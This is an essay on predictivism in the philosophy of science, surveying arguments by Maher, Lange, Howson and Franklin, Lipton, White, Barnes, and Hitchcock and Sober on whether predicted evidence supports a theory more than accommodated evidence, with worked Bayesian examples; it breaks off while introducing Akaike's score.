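Paul Horwich argued against predictivism in 1982 with a comparison that Maher (1988) describes and rejects in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. Suppose a theorist insisted on a theory that fits certain data. Horwich thought her insistence bears on whether the theory is true only because it lets us infer that the theory fits the data. He compared her to a man who insisted on buying a green car. If we wonder whether the previous owner had painted the car a permanent green, Horwich thought, the only relevant fact is that the car is green.

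Maher points out that we also learn from the man's insistence that the car was green when he bought it. For all we knew otherwise, he might have had it painted later, so his insistence makes it more probable that the previous owner painted it. Predictivists think that insisting on a fit usually makes a theory less probable, so the example doesn't directly help them. But it shows that we can learn more from knowing that someone set a requirement than from knowing only that it was met. Maher objects that Horwich assumes this never happens with theories, which is the point in dispute.

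Collins (1994), in *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation*, notes that some philosophers had based a whole defence of scientific realism on the success of novel predictions. Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful theories are at least close to the truth. A common argument for predictivism uses similar reasoning. If a theorist built her theory to fit a fact, that explains why it fits, but if she did not, only the theory's truth could explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins and others replied that it makes no sense to look for a cause of the fit. Einstein's equations entail Mercury's movement no matter who wrote them down, just as 91 is divisible by 7 no matter who does the division.

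This reply defeats the argument as it stands, but it does not explain how the theorist came to choose a theory that entails the fact. If she did not choose it because it entails the fact, one possible explanation is that she is good at choosing theories.

### What an observer does not know

Hempel, Lakatos and others argued that a theory's probability given the evidence cannot depend on when the theorist learned of that evidence. Maher, following Herbert Simon, answers that the total evidence can include the fact that the theorist predicted the data. Whether that fact changes the theory's probability depends on what else the observer knows.

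Suppose theory A's author predicted the fact, and theory B's author used it to fix the parameter. A colleague tosses a coin to choose between A and fitted B, and seals the chosen theory in an envelope. An observer who knows all the probabilities should give the theory in the envelope a 0.39 probability of being true, halfway between A's 0.714 and fitted B's 0.071. If she learns that its author predicted the fact, she can tell that it is A and should raise the probability to 0.714, and if she learns that its author fitted it to the fact, she should lower the probability to 0.071. But once she has read the theory, learning its history should not change her probability, because the history was only evidence of which theory was in the envelope.

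Keynes and Howson are right about the observer who has opened the envelope, which counts against strong predictivism but not weak predictivism. The weak version still applies to the many people who must judge theories they cannot fully assess. Keynes nearly accepted this when he wrote that a theory proposed before the statistics has presumably "not been adopted for no reason at all". Someone who cannot examine the reasons can still take the prediction as a sign that they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Keynes and Howson wrote before philosophers distinguished weak predictivism from strong, so it is unclear what they would have said about the weak version.

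Even someone who knows exactly what a theory claims may learn something from its history. Mortera and Thompson describe a murder case, closely based on a real one in California, in which the defendant says that he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was Samoan. About 1 per cent of the city's people are Pacific Islanders. DNA from the scene, which is not the defendant's or the victim's, is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan. With the other evidence included, their model gives a 36 per cent probability of guilt if the defendant had not heard about the DNA when he told his story, and over 90 per cent if he had.

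The jurors know what he claims and what the laboratory found, but they cannot tell directly whether he saw what he describes. Readers of a scientific theory may be in a similar position if its author has knowledge or skill that they cannot inspect. Maher's own argument for predictivism is that successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method.

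## Maher: success shows that the method is reliable

Maher's argument for predictivism begins with two coin-tossing examples. In the first, an experimenter tosses a normal-looking coin 99 times while a subject writes down the results, which show no pattern. The experimenter then asks her for the results of the first 100 tosses, so she reads out the 99 she has written down and adds that the 100th will be heads. In the second, a different subject has to name all 100 results before the first toss. He gives a jumbled list that ends in heads, and the first 99 tosses all match it.

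Maher asked people how probable it was that the 100th toss would be heads. They said about a half for the subject who had seen the first 99 tosses and close to one for the subject who had not. If the 99 results are the same in both experiments, the two subjects have asserted the same hypothesis and the same evidence agrees with it. The experiments then differ only in whether the subject saw the results before asserting the hypothesis, which is the difference the dispute is about.

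People gave Maher a simple reason for their answers. Anyone can read out results they have already written down, so doing it is no sign that they know anything about the next toss. But hardly anyone could predict 99 tosses correctly by guessing. Someone who gets them all right probably has a reliable method, even if nobody can think what it is, and that is a reason to trust their prediction of the next toss. Maher thought that scientists reason the same way, for instance when Dmitri Mendeleev's successful predictions of new elements made his search for patterns among the known ones look like a good method.

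The example is about use-novelty, because the predictions would be just as impressive if the experimenter had tossed the coin a week earlier and hidden the results. Maher obscured this in his first paper by introducing predictivism as a claim about what people knew when a theory was proposed, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he clarified in 1993 that he meant use-novelty.

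Maher reported only the opinions of people he had talked to. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, put a similar question to 101 people online. In the story, one doctor diagnoses a patient from his symptoms and correctly predicts which three of 20 routine tests will come back positive. Another doctor sees both the symptoms and the test results before diagnosing a different disease. Participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable. They also tended to think his diagnosis more probable, but this effect was weaker and was significant in only one of two statistical tests. When they explained their probabilities, 29 people preferred the predicted diagnosis, 13 preferred the other one and 59 had no preference, mostly because both doctors had the same evidence.

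These answers fit Maher's explanation fairly well, since the prediction raised people's opinion of the doctor more than their opinion of the diagnosis. But unlike the coin example, the story does not hold the theory fixed, because the doctors named different diseases. Some participants drew the opposite conclusion and suspected the predicting doctor of looking for confirmation of what he already believed.

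### From success to truth

Maher wanted to derive his conclusion from the rules of probability without assuming it. Richmond Campbell and Thomas Vinci had published a similar derivation in 1982, but they assumed that a theory is very unlikely to be close to the truth if we know only that it accommodated its evidence. Maher pointed out that their opponents would reject this assumption.

T stands for the 100 results that a subject asserts, and E for the first 99. M is whatever method the subject used to arrive at T, and M_T is the statement that M produced T. O is the statement that the subject had E to work with. R is the statement that M is completely reliable, so that anything it produces is true. Maher simplifies the mathematics by assuming that a method that isn't completely reliable is random, no better than picking a hypothesis blindly.

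He first shows that M is more likely to be reliable if it predicted E than if it accommodated E:

P(R | M_T and E and not-O) > P(R | M_T and E and O)

He then shows that this makes T itself more probable:

P(T | M_T and E and not-O) > P(T | M_T and E and O)

Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in a million that a subject has a reliable method. If the subject has seen the 99 results, she will repeat them whether or not her method is reliable. If she is guessing, she will then call heads on the next toss with a probability of a half. If her method is reliable, she will call heads whenever the coin is going to land heads, which also has a probability of a half. Her list is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that her method is reliable stays at one in a million.

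Now suppose she had to predict all 100 tosses in advance. Given the results of the first 99, a reliable method would have predicted those results followed by heads with a probability of 1/2, because only the last toss is still unknown. A guesser would have produced the same list with a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2⁹⁹, or about 6 followed by 29 zeros, which far outweighs prior odds of a million to one against her having a reliable method.

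To get from the method to the hypothesis, write r for the probability that the method is reliable, taking everything else into account. T is certainly true if the method is reliable. If it is random, T is true only if the 100th toss happens to be heads, which has a probability of a half. Therefore:

P(T) = r + (1 − r) × 0.5

After accommodation, r is still 0.000001 and the 100th call has a probability of 0.5000005 of being right. After 99 correct predictions, r is so close to 1 that the last call is practically certain. Shorter records have less effect:

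| Correct predictions | Probability that the method is reliable | Probability that the next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 99 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

If reliable methods are very rare, a subject who makes ten correct calls in a row is still probably guessing. Suppose there are a billion subjects, of whom 1,000 have a reliable method and the rest are guessing. After ten tosses, all 1,000 reliable subjects have perfect records, but so do nearly a million guessers. After 20 tosses, only about 950 guessers still have perfect records, and after 30 there is probably one at most.

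The prior of one in a million is only an illustration. Someone who starts at one in a trillion needs 40 correct calls instead of 20 to reach a probability of about a half. After 99 correct calls, an observer would need a prior of around one in 10^30 to still think that the subject was probably guessing.

Scientific theories seldom have 99 separate successes, but a scientific prediction can be much harder to get right by luck than a coin toss. If a random method had one chance in a thousand of getting a measurement right, one success would count for about as much as ten correct tosses. Two independent successes of this kind would raise the probability that the method is reliable from one in a million to about a half. If both predictions followed from the same lucky assumption, they would count as only one success.

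Maher concluded that how a scientist arrives at a theory bears on how well the evidence supports it, which Popper and many other philosophers had denied. If some methods lead to the truth more often than others, knowing which one a scientist used gives us a reason to trust or distrust the resulting theory. Maher suspected that eminent philosophers had failed to explain the value of prediction because they had ruled out this kind of explanation from the start.

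### Conditions for the argument

Maher was unusual among predictivists in saying when the thesis would be false. If d is the probability that T is true when the method is random, his result can be written as a formula:

advantage of prediction = (r after prediction − r after accommodation) × (1 − d)

For the coin, d is a half. The advantage is zero if the prediction tells the observer nothing about the method.

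Prediction has no advantage over accommodation for an observer who has already made up her mind about the subject's method. In either experiment, she will trust the 100th call completely if she is certain that the method is reliable, and give it a probability of one half if she is certain that the subject is guessing, attributing 99 correct predictions to luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Maher as a weak predictivist because he values prediction only as a sign of reliability. Hudson observes that prediction has its special value when people thought the method implausible beforehand. With a prior of 0.9 for a reliable method, the call after accommodation would already have a probability of 0.95, and no record of predictions could add more than 0.05.

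Maher also assumes that being shown the data is not evidence about the method. Suppose that competent forecasters usually ask to see the data first, while cranks usually don't. An observer might reasonably put the prior probability of being reliable at one in a thousand for those who ask and one in a million for those who call the tosses blind. Someone who then called five tosses correctly would have a probability of only about one in 31,000 of being reliable, and would be less credible than someone who had read the results back. The blind forecaster would need ten correct calls to be as credible.

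A random method must also behave alike in the two experiments. Maher imagines a guesser who nearly always follows one fixed sequence, which begins with tails and has heads in the 100th place. If he has to call every toss, he says heads for the 100th, but if the experimenter first shows him 99 results, he starts his sequence at the 100th toss and says tails. A subject who has seen the 99 results and says heads for the next toss is therefore almost certainly not this guesser, so in this strange case accommodation can be excellent evidence of a reliable method.

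The experimenter can also spoil the comparison. Suppose he has already tossed the coin 100 times. He shows the subject the first 99 results if the 100th was heads, and asks for predictions of all 100 if it was tails. If a subject who had to predict all 100 gets the first 99 right and predicts heads for the last, an observer who knows how the experimenter chose can be sure that the last prediction is wrong.

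Maher thought that such arrangements were rare in science. But one of his assumptions is less secure than he made it sound. Unlike the subjects in his experiments, scientists can decline to make a prediction. His proof requires that scientists with a reliable method be at least as likely as those with a random one to make a prediction without seeing the evidence. He defends this in Mendeleev's case by treating boldness as a sign of confidence, and confidence as evidence for the method, or at least not evidence against it. Yet in some fields the people who understand the subject best may be the most reluctant to make definite predictions. Boldness would then count against a forecaster, who would need a better record to make up for it.

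It is also unclear what counts as a scientist's method. Maher deliberately leaves this vague, referring only to "the subject's method of predicting coin tosses". The vagueness is harmless in the coin-toss example, where the observer only wants to know whether the same person's next prediction will be right. But Balmer found a successful formula by looking for numerical patterns, and astronomers arrived in the same way at Bode's law, which failed for Neptune. If looking for numerical patterns is a single method, its record is mixed, but if Balmer's way of doing it was a separate method, that method had an excellent but short record. Maher's formula does not determine which description to use, and the prior probability of R may be very different for each.

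### Degrees of reliability

The assumption that every method is either perfect or random is unrealistic, because it implies that a subject who calls 98 tosses correctly and misses one must have been guessing. Maher promised in 1988 to drop this assumption, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed in 1990 that prediction still has an advantage over accommodation if methods can have any degree of reliability.

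Suppose, in a variation on the coin example, that there is still one chance in a million that the subject is not guessing, but that if she has some skill, her rate of correct calls is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100 per cent. After 20 correct calls, the probability that she has some skill is only about 0.09. This is lower than the 0.51 in the original example, where the only alternative to guessing was perfection, because a moderately skilled caller would probably have made a mistake by then. After 99 correct calls, she almost certainly has a great deal of skill, and the probability that her next call will be right is about 0.99. If she had only read the results back, that probability would still be barely above a half.

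This version is more useful for judging real forecasters, who make mistakes. A subject who got 95 out of 99 tosses right would still be astonishing.

### Lange's alternating coin

In 2001 the philosopher Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. One subject predicts all 99, another sees them before predicting anything, and both say that the 100th toss will continue the pattern. Their predictions for the 100th toss now seem almost equally trustworthy. Lange concluded that the difference in trustworthiness in the original example did not come from prediction as such.

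The arithmetic supports his judgement about the new example. Suppose there was one chance in a million that something about the coin, or the way the experimenter tosses it, makes the results alternate. A fair coin would almost never produce 99 alternating results, so an observer who sees them should be practically certain that the pattern will continue, even if she doesn't know what anybody predicted. In Maher's formula, d has risen from a half to almost 1, so the advantage of prediction is close to zero, however much the predictions reveal about the method.

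Lange's example therefore doesn't refute Maher's proof, which requires only that d be less than 1. But it shows that prediction's advantage can be far too small to matter, because an observer has little need for the theorist's record when the evidence makes a pattern obvious.

Lange explained the difference between the two examples with an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A statement is an arbitrary conjunction if it joins several claims and establishing one of them gives no reason to believe the others. "Copper conducts electricity and Lima is the capital of Peru" is an arbitrary conjunction. A jumbled list of 100 tosses seems to be one too, because the first 99 results are no guide to the last. In a list of alternating results, however, each toss that fits the pattern is a reason to expect the next one to fit. Lange thought that when someone correctly predicts a jumbled list, we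 begin to suspect "something we have not noticed that ties the sequence together".

Lange also suggested that scientists who accommodate evidence tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz, for example, had a theory of electricity and light in which light travelled through the ether. When optical experiments failed to detect any motion relative to the ether, Lorentz added the hypothesis that objects moving through it contract. Lange argued that evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of the theory, or vice versa. He thought this was essentially why Einstein dismissed the hypothesis as ad hoc.

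This explains some of the suspicion of accommodation without appealing to the theorist's reliability. It also gives readers something to look for, since they can often see from the theory itself whether its parts support each other. Lange did not say whether scientists use a theory's history as a clue to that mutual support.

Lange's diagnosis works less well when nothing connects the tosses. Suppose the experimenter tossed the coin yesterday and filmed it, and the successful subject has secretly watched the film. Other people still can't infer anything about the 100th result from the first 99. Yet the subject's record is an excellent reason to trust his last prediction, because it shows that he has some access to the results. Lange could say that the film connects the tosses, but he would then be describing how the subject learned the results, which Maher would call the subject's method.

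Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), rejects Lange's diagnosis and regards Maher's account as an imperfect version of his own. He also complains that Maher never finds a scientifically important way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. This is a fair objection to the thesis as Maher introduced it in 1988, but it has less force against the thesis Maher later said he had meant, which concerns use-novelty and does not depend on the order.

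### Howson and Franklin's objection

Howson and Franklin (1991), in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, attacked both Maher's conclusion about science and the assumptions behind his proof. They agreed with him about the coin and gave a shorter calculation of the same result. As Howson later described it, they treated the subject who sees the tosses as a device that takes in data and produces a forecast. The device will repeat whatever 99 results it is given, so the results it repeats are no evidence of whether its forecasts are reliable.

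They thought science was different because they took Mendeleev's method to be the periodic table itself. On that definition, saying that the method is reliable means saying that the theory is true. The theory entails the same elements whether or not its author already knew about them, so they support it equally either way. In a passage Hudson quotes, they argue instead that the discoveries carried so much weight because no other plausible theory at the time accounted for the elements.

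Howson and Franklin's conclusion follows from their definition of the method, but Maher had defined it differently. He meant the practice of looking for patterns in the properties of the elements, which could have led Mendeleev to some other theory. Chemists could reasonably ask how often that practice leads to the truth, a question that does not arise under Howson and Franklin's definition. Successful predictions would help answer it.

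Howson and Franklin had a better argument, which used a thought experiment. Suppose a chemist publishes a theory that fits some newly discovered elements, and later reveals that he had worked it out before anyone discovered them. Howson and Franklin thought it absurd that this revelation should affect how strongly the elements support his theory. They also quoted Yuval Ne'eman, one of the physicists behind the "eightfold way", a scheme for classifying particles that successfully predicted the omega minus particle. Ne'eman thought the scheme would have been just as effective if physicists had found the particle first.

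Hudson replies that a predictivist can accept both judgements if she cares about use-novelty and the discoveries would not have been used to build the theory anyway. But the chemist's colleagues may not know whether that is so. If the subject who read out 99 tosses and added heads now produced an envelope, sealed before the first toss, that contained her whole list, everyone would take her last prediction much more seriously. If a similar envelope makes less difference for a chemist, that is because other chemists can study his theory and see that the elements follow from a few general principles, much as anyone can see that tosses alternate. The envelope would matter a good deal for a theory that hardly anyone else can assess.

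In another of Howson's examples, so many computers print different sequences of ones and zeros that one of them is certain to match the 99 tosses. Its match is not evidence that it can predict coin tosses. Maher's proof does not apply because it requires the prior probability that a computer is reliable to be greater than zero, and Howson sets it to zero.

But a similar difficulty arises with less extreme numbers. If a million people each guess 20 tosses, there is about a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them will get every toss right. Suppose an observer thinks the chance that anyone in the crowd has a reliable method is one in a million. The prior probability that any given person has one is then about one in a trillion, and 20 correct calls raise it only to about one in a million. The same record gave a probability of 0.51 when the observer's prior for that particular subject was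 one in a million. A perfect record therefore leaves a reliable method much less probable when it is the best of many and the observer doubts that anyone has such a method.

In *Howson and Franklin on Prediction* (1993), Maher rejected their criticism but allowed that Bayesians who deny the value of prediction may have "dimly grasped" a grain of truth. Douglas and Magnus quote the historian Stephen Brush, who noted in 1994 that philosophers disagreed about whether Bayesian analysis favours novel predictions, and that each answer had been used both to call the analysis valid and to call it invalid. Bayes' rule can give either result, depending on the probabilities people put into it. Maher included a probability that the theorist's method is reliable, while Howson and Franklin, when they turned from coins to chemistry, included only the probability that the theory is true.

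## Lipton, White and Barnes: what a prediction reveals about the theorist

Maher's coin-tossing subject has a method that nobody else can examine, so other people can judge it only by its results. Scientists usually publish their reasons along with their theories, and colleagues can check both. Peter Lipton, Roger White and Eric Barnes tried to show that those colleagues can still learn something from a successful prediction that they would not learn from reading the theory.

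### Lipton's fudging argument

Lipton used to ask his audiences to vote on whether predictions tend to support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. Lipton (1998) reported in *Cambridge Contributions* that most of those who voted said yes, and a large minority said it made no difference. He agreed with the majority but thought people often gave bad reasons for it. Some say that a theory built around its data is ad hoc. If "ad hoc" only means "purpose-built", they are repeating that the theory accommodates the data. If it means "poorly supported", they are assuming what they need to show.

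Others say that a theory is tested only when it makes a prediction. Lipton illustrated this with his two sons. Jacob shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bull's-eye. Jonah shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bull's-eye around his arrow. Jacob deserves more credit as an archer, but Lipton thought that the comparison confuses the theorist with the theory. A scientist who accommodates data doesn't risk embarrassment, but her finished theory would still have been wrong if the data had come out differently, as Howson also pointed out.

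Lipton found an argument from choice more convincing. Scientists can choose which predictions to test, but they must take existing data as they find them. A scientist who wants to convince her colleagues will pick predictions that would strongly support her theory if they came true, such as those that allow very precise measurement. This gives predictions an advantage as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular result would have counted for more if she had predicted it.

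Lipton's fudging argument starts from the fact that scientists want theories that are simple and also fit a wide variety of evidence. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a list of the evidence fits all of it, and a theory that needn't fit any evidence can be as simple as you like. A scientist with awkward data may sacrifice some simplicity to fit them, perhaps without noticing, by adding a special exception. If she doesn't know the result yet, she has no motive to do this and wouldn't know which exception to add. Lipton compared her to a doctor in a double-blind drug trial, who judges his patients more reliably because he doesn't know which are taking the drug.

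The usual example of a fudge comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists believed that things give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn, but some substances weighed more after burning. Friedrich Gren and others suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, so that losing it makes a thing heavier. This fitted the results but conflicted with the general belief that nothing weighs less than zero, and with the fact that many things get lighter when they burn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hypothesis was ad hoc in the sense that it did not cohere with what chemists already believed.

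But chemists could see this without knowing whether Gren had thought of the idea before or after the weighing. Even some supporters of phlogiston found the idea unconvincing. If every fudge were as obvious as this one, scientists could ignore a theory's history and just look for fudges.

Lipton answered that scientists are imperfect judges of how well a theory holds together. He distinguished the support a theory actually has from the support a scientist thinks it has. A theorist may consider her adjustment natural when it isn't, and her colleagues may miss the problem too. Suppose that 30 out of 100 theories fitted to known data contain a serious fudge, and that a careful referee spots 20 of them. Of the 80 theories she approves, 10 are fudged. The referee therefore has some reason to be wary of an accommodating theory even after finding nothing wrong with it. If she could spot all 30, she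 would learn nothing more from knowing that a theory accommodated its data.

The more fudges a capable evaluator misses, therefore, the more of the argument still applies to her. She will probably miss few in a short theory with few assumptions. Douglas and Magnus note that scientists have no formal measure of whether a whole theory has been adjusted too much, and they consider direct judgements of simplicity contentious, so even experts may miss many fudges in a complicated theory.

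### White's archer

White revived the archer analogy. Like Collins, he accepted that nothing causes a theory to entail a fact. But we can still ask why a theorist selected a theory that entails the fact. She may have designed it to entail the fact, or her selection may have been reliably aimed at the truth, which for White meant roughly that the way she selected it "gave her a good chance of arriving at the truth".

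If a theorist designed her theory to entail a fact, the design explains why they fit, so the fit is no evidence that she tends to select true theories. If she didn't, the fit is evidence that she does, because a theorist who tends to select true theories will tend to select ones that get the facts right. Likewise, we learn nothing about how well Jonah shoots from the bull's-eye he painted, but we do learn something about Jacob's skill from his hit. Lipton was right that skill belongs to the archer, but we have more reason to believe a theory if it came from someone whose theories are usually true.

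Suppose an observer thinks a theorist is equally likely to have good aim, which means she selects a true theory 80 per cent of the time, or poor aim, which means she does so 10 per cent of the time. Every true theory fits a certain fact, and so does one false theory in ten. If she selects a theory without using the fact and it fits, the probability that she has good aim rises from 0.5 to 0.81, and the probability that the theory is true is 0.89. Now suppose she knew the fact and kept selecting theories in the same way until one fitted. She was bound to find a fit, so the probability that she has good aim stays at 0.5, and the probability that the theory is true is 0.75. The gap is modest because most false theories don't fit the fact and are ruled out in both cases.

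So far this is close to Maher's argument about reliable methods. White went further and claimed to defend strong predictivism. He imagined an observer who has the theory and all the evidence and background knowledge that the scientific community had at the time. She still doesn't know exactly how reliable the community's instruments, its standards for weighing evidence, or human perception are. If those standards lead a theorist to a theory that then gets right a fact he didn't use to build it, the observer has a further reason to trust the standards, and so to trust the theory.

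Nobody fully knows how reliable their own standards are, but an observer may not need a theorist's prediction to find out. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses a tumour from a scan, and a biopsy then confirms it. A second radiologist makes the same diagnosis from the same scan, but only after reading the biopsy report. A third doctor now has both the scan and the report. If she can tell that the scan alone justified the diagnosis, she can see that the ordinary standards for reading scans gave the right answer in this case, even if she learns of the diagnosis only from the radiologist who had seen the report.

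But she has seen the report too. Once people know that a shadow is a tumour, they find it hard to judge how it would have looked to someone who didn't know. The first radiologist made his diagnosis without hindsight, so his success is better evidence about the standards than her reconstruction is. White's argument therefore gives prediction an advantage even for an observer who has all the evidence, unless she can be sure that hindsight doesn't affect how she weighs it.

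Whether this is strong predictivism depends partly on how the term is defined. The prediction helps White's observer only as a sign of reliability, so someone who already knew how reliable the standards were would gain nothing from it. Barnes (2008), in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, also argued that scientists have limited insight into their own reliability, yet he announced "the demise of strong predictivism" in a chapter title.

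### Barnes on endorsement

Barnes begins by imagining someone who has inherited money and must choose between two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why certain investments rose and fell over the past five years. One published his account before the five years began, and the other produced hers afterwards. Many people would hire the first adviser without hesitation.

Barnes used the term "biographicalism" for the view that such facts about a person's life bear on a theory's credibility, and he thought it explained why so many philosophers rejected predictivism. Critics found the idea absurd. They also objected on practical grounds that scientists seldom know how a rival constructed a theory. Gardner pointed out that historians may learn this from unpublished papers only years after the rivalry is over.

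Barnes's solution was to define novelty by someone's grounds for endorsing a theory rather than by how the theorist built it. For him, a scientist endorses a theory when she publicly gives it a probability at least as high as the evaluator's own, and high enough that she would deserve credit if the theory later succeeded. A fact is novel relative to her if her reasons for that probability don't include having observed the fact.

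Suppose a geologist invents a theory of a mass extinction purely to explain a layer of clay. She thinks little of it until she finds that the fossil record supports it, and then declares in print that the fossils alone convince her. The clay isn't use-novel, because she built the theory to fit it, but it is novel in Barnes's sense. If she had instead thought of the theory before she knew about the clay, but dismissed it until she learned of the clay, the clay would be use-novel but not novel in Barnes's sense. His definition seems to give the better answer in both cases, since coming up with an idea is little sign that a theorist knew anything if she dismissed it herself.

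The definition also allows for degrees of prediction. A theorist who gives her theory a probability of 0.95 predicts its consequences more firmly than one who gives it 0.7, and she should gain or lose more credibility from the result. And the definition preserves the traditional distinction between discovering a theory and justifying it. A chemist can get a theory from a dream, as long as she has good reasons for it by the time she endorses it.

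But a theorist who knows about the clay may be mistaken when she says that the fossils alone convince her. If she published her endorsement before anyone had found the clay, other people can be much surer that it didn't depend on the clay. Temporal novelty therefore helps, as it does with Gardner's worry that theorists may tailor theories to known facts without noticing.

Barnes then distinguished virtuous endorsers, who state a probability that matches their evidence and background beliefs, from unvirtuous ones, who do not. An unvirtuous endorser may say 0.9 when her own reasons warrant 0.4, for instance because her colleagues expect her to support the theory. If people are especially prone to this when they already know that a theory fits the data, evaluators can protect themselves by giving accommodations less credit. This extends Lipton's worry from fudged theories to exaggerated confidence.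 Barnes's more original claim was that prediction has an advantage even if every endorser is virtuous.

### Peter, Alex and Eva

To show this, Barnes imagined an evaluator, Eva, who treats other scientists' stated probabilities as evidence. In one scenario she hears Peter endorse a theory T, which entails a fact N, without relying on any observation of N. In the other she hears the endorsement from Alex, who does rely on N. T was randomly generated, so its origin can't favour either man.

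Suppose Peter has background beliefs that lead him to give T a probability of 0.9. Alex lacks those beliefs and gives it only 0.2. Both think that N is certain if T is true and has a probability of 0.1 if T is false. When N turns out to be true, Peter's probability for T rises to 0.99 and Alex's rises to 0.71, and Alex then endorses T too.

Eva shares Alex's starting point, so if she hears only from him, she should also arrive at 0.71. If she hears from Peter, she learns that he has some reason for believing T. She doesn't know what it is, and thinks there is an even chance that it is sound. That even chance alone would give T a probability of 0.85 once N is known. But N was much more likely if Peter's reason is sound (0.91) than if it isn't (0.28). N therefore raises the probability that his reason is sound from 0.5 to 0.76, which raises the probability of T to 0.92.

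Eva's extra confidence thus has two sources, which Barnes called the two roots of predictivism. Peter was willing to endorse T without N, which is evidence that he has a good reason, and N turned out as he expected, which is evidence that the reason is sound. Alex's endorsement offers neither kind of evidence. Barnes wrote that novel success is "evidence for the credibility of the endorser" and, more specifically, for the endorser's background beliefs (quoted in Magnus 2011, *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*).

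In this example Peter ends up more confident than Alex, which may seem to give him an unfair advantage. Barnes therefore constructed a second comparison in which both men finish with the same probability. To get from 0.2 to Peter's 0.99, Alex would have to think N about 360 times as probable if T is true as if T is false, whereas Peter thinks it 10 times as probable. Barnes showed that, under his assumptions, Eva should still be more confident after hearing from Peter. Alex's high confidence depends on his beliefs about how strongly N supports T, and observing N does not confirm those beliefs.

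### Objections to Barnes

Clark Glymour reviewed Barnes's book in 2008 for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He found the argument based on N turning out to be true much more convincing than the rest of the case, and attacked the claim that Peter's endorsement alone is evidence of a good reason. Barnes had defended this claim by saying that competent scientists don't endorse theories on insufficient evidence. Glymour replied that the history of science is full of endorsements that seem, in retrospect, to have had too little evidence behind them. Peter might be perfectly rational and simply have started with a higher prior than Alex.

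The size of the advantage depends a good deal on how likely Eva already thought it was that Peter had a sound reason. If she thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that he has one, N raises that chance to about 3 per cent. The probability of T is then 0.72, compared with 0.71 if she had heard from Alex. The advantage never quite disappears, but Peter's success on a single fact can't impress Eva much unless she has some independent reason to take him seriously, such as a long record of earlier successes.

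Magnus adds that people trust an expert only within the bounds of his or her expertise, and have to judge those bounds using their own beliefs about the subject. If Peter predicted an eclipse, Eva should trust him about the next eclipse. But however good his record is, she needs some idea of whether the same knowledge is relevant to earthquakes before she can decide whether to trust him about those.

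Glymour was also unpersuaded that Barnes had explained how scientists think. Barnes distinguished "tempered" predictivism, on which scientists use prediction as a sign of some other merit, from "thin" predictivism, on which prediction only tends to accompany that merit. His evidence that scientists use prediction this way came from one disputed episode, the reception of Mendeleev's periodic table. Glymour asked why philosophers with a psychological thesis did not run psychological experiments. Strittmatter and colleagues later ran such an experiment, their study of predicting and accommodating doctors, but they tested members of the public rather than scientists.

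Jarrett Leplin and David Harker also criticised the book, and Barnes replied to all three critics in *The Roots of Predictivism* (2014). Harker had worried in 2008 that talk of weak predictivism might mislead people into thinking predictive success matters more than other signs of a good theory, including endorsement by reliable scientists. Barnes's account partly meets this worry, because it makes prediction valuable as a way to identify reliable scientists. He still presents the two roots as the basis of his view in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject.

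An evaluator who can assess Peter's reason herself doesn't need his endorsement. Suppose Eva asks him what the reason is and still thinks it has an even chance of being sound. She can work out that N supports the reason and that T now has a probability of 0.92, and she would get the same figure if Alex had told her about the reason after seeing N. Peter's prediction is useful to her only while she can't assess what he knows. That may be a long time if he can't put it into words, as when a geologist with thirty years in the field is sure that a hillside will slip but can't fully explain why.

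## Hitchcock and Sober: prediction guards against overfitting

Lipton worried that a scientist with awkward data may adjust her theory too much to fit them, but he had no way to measure how much is too much. Statisticians can measure this fairly well when the theory is a curve drawn through measurements. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), the philosophers Hitchcock and Sober applied the statisticians' work to the dispute and suggested that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against fitting their data too closely.

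### Fitting a curve to noisy data

Suppose a tap runs into an empty tank and the water rises by a steady 10 centimetres a minute. Someone who doesn't know the rate measures the depth after one, two, three and four minutes. Ripples make each reading wrong by a centimetre, so she writes down 11, 19, 31 and 39 when the true depths are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Statisticians call such chance errors noise.

The best-fitting straight line misses her readings by between 0.4 and 1.2 centimetres. A cubic curve, which can bend twice, passes through all four exactly. But if she extends the cubic to five minutes, it gives a depth of 35 centimetres, less than at four minutes, although the tap is still running. The line gives 49, and the true depth is 50. If she chose the cubic, she would be overfitting, because she would be treating the ripples as part of how the tank fills. Errors of one centimetre in her readings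 would then lead to an error of 15 centimetres in her prediction.

Douglas and Magnus point out that some polynomial will pass through any set of points, unless the set contains two different readings for the same moment. A perfect fit is therefore no achievement, but a very simple curve can be just as bad. A flat line at 25 centimetres would show neither the ripples nor the tank filling. The curve-fitting problem is how to balance simplicity against fit.

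### Akaike's score

In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Sober recommended a solution based on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. In this literature a model is a whole family of curves. "The depth is *a* plus *b* times the number of minutes" is a model that covers every straight line, and *a* and *b* are its adjustable parameters. Write L(M) for the curve in model M that fits the data best, and k for the number of adjustable parameters in M. Then:

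Akaike's score for M = log P(data | L(M)) − k

The first term is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the best curve gives to the data. A better fit makes this term higher, and a higher score is better.

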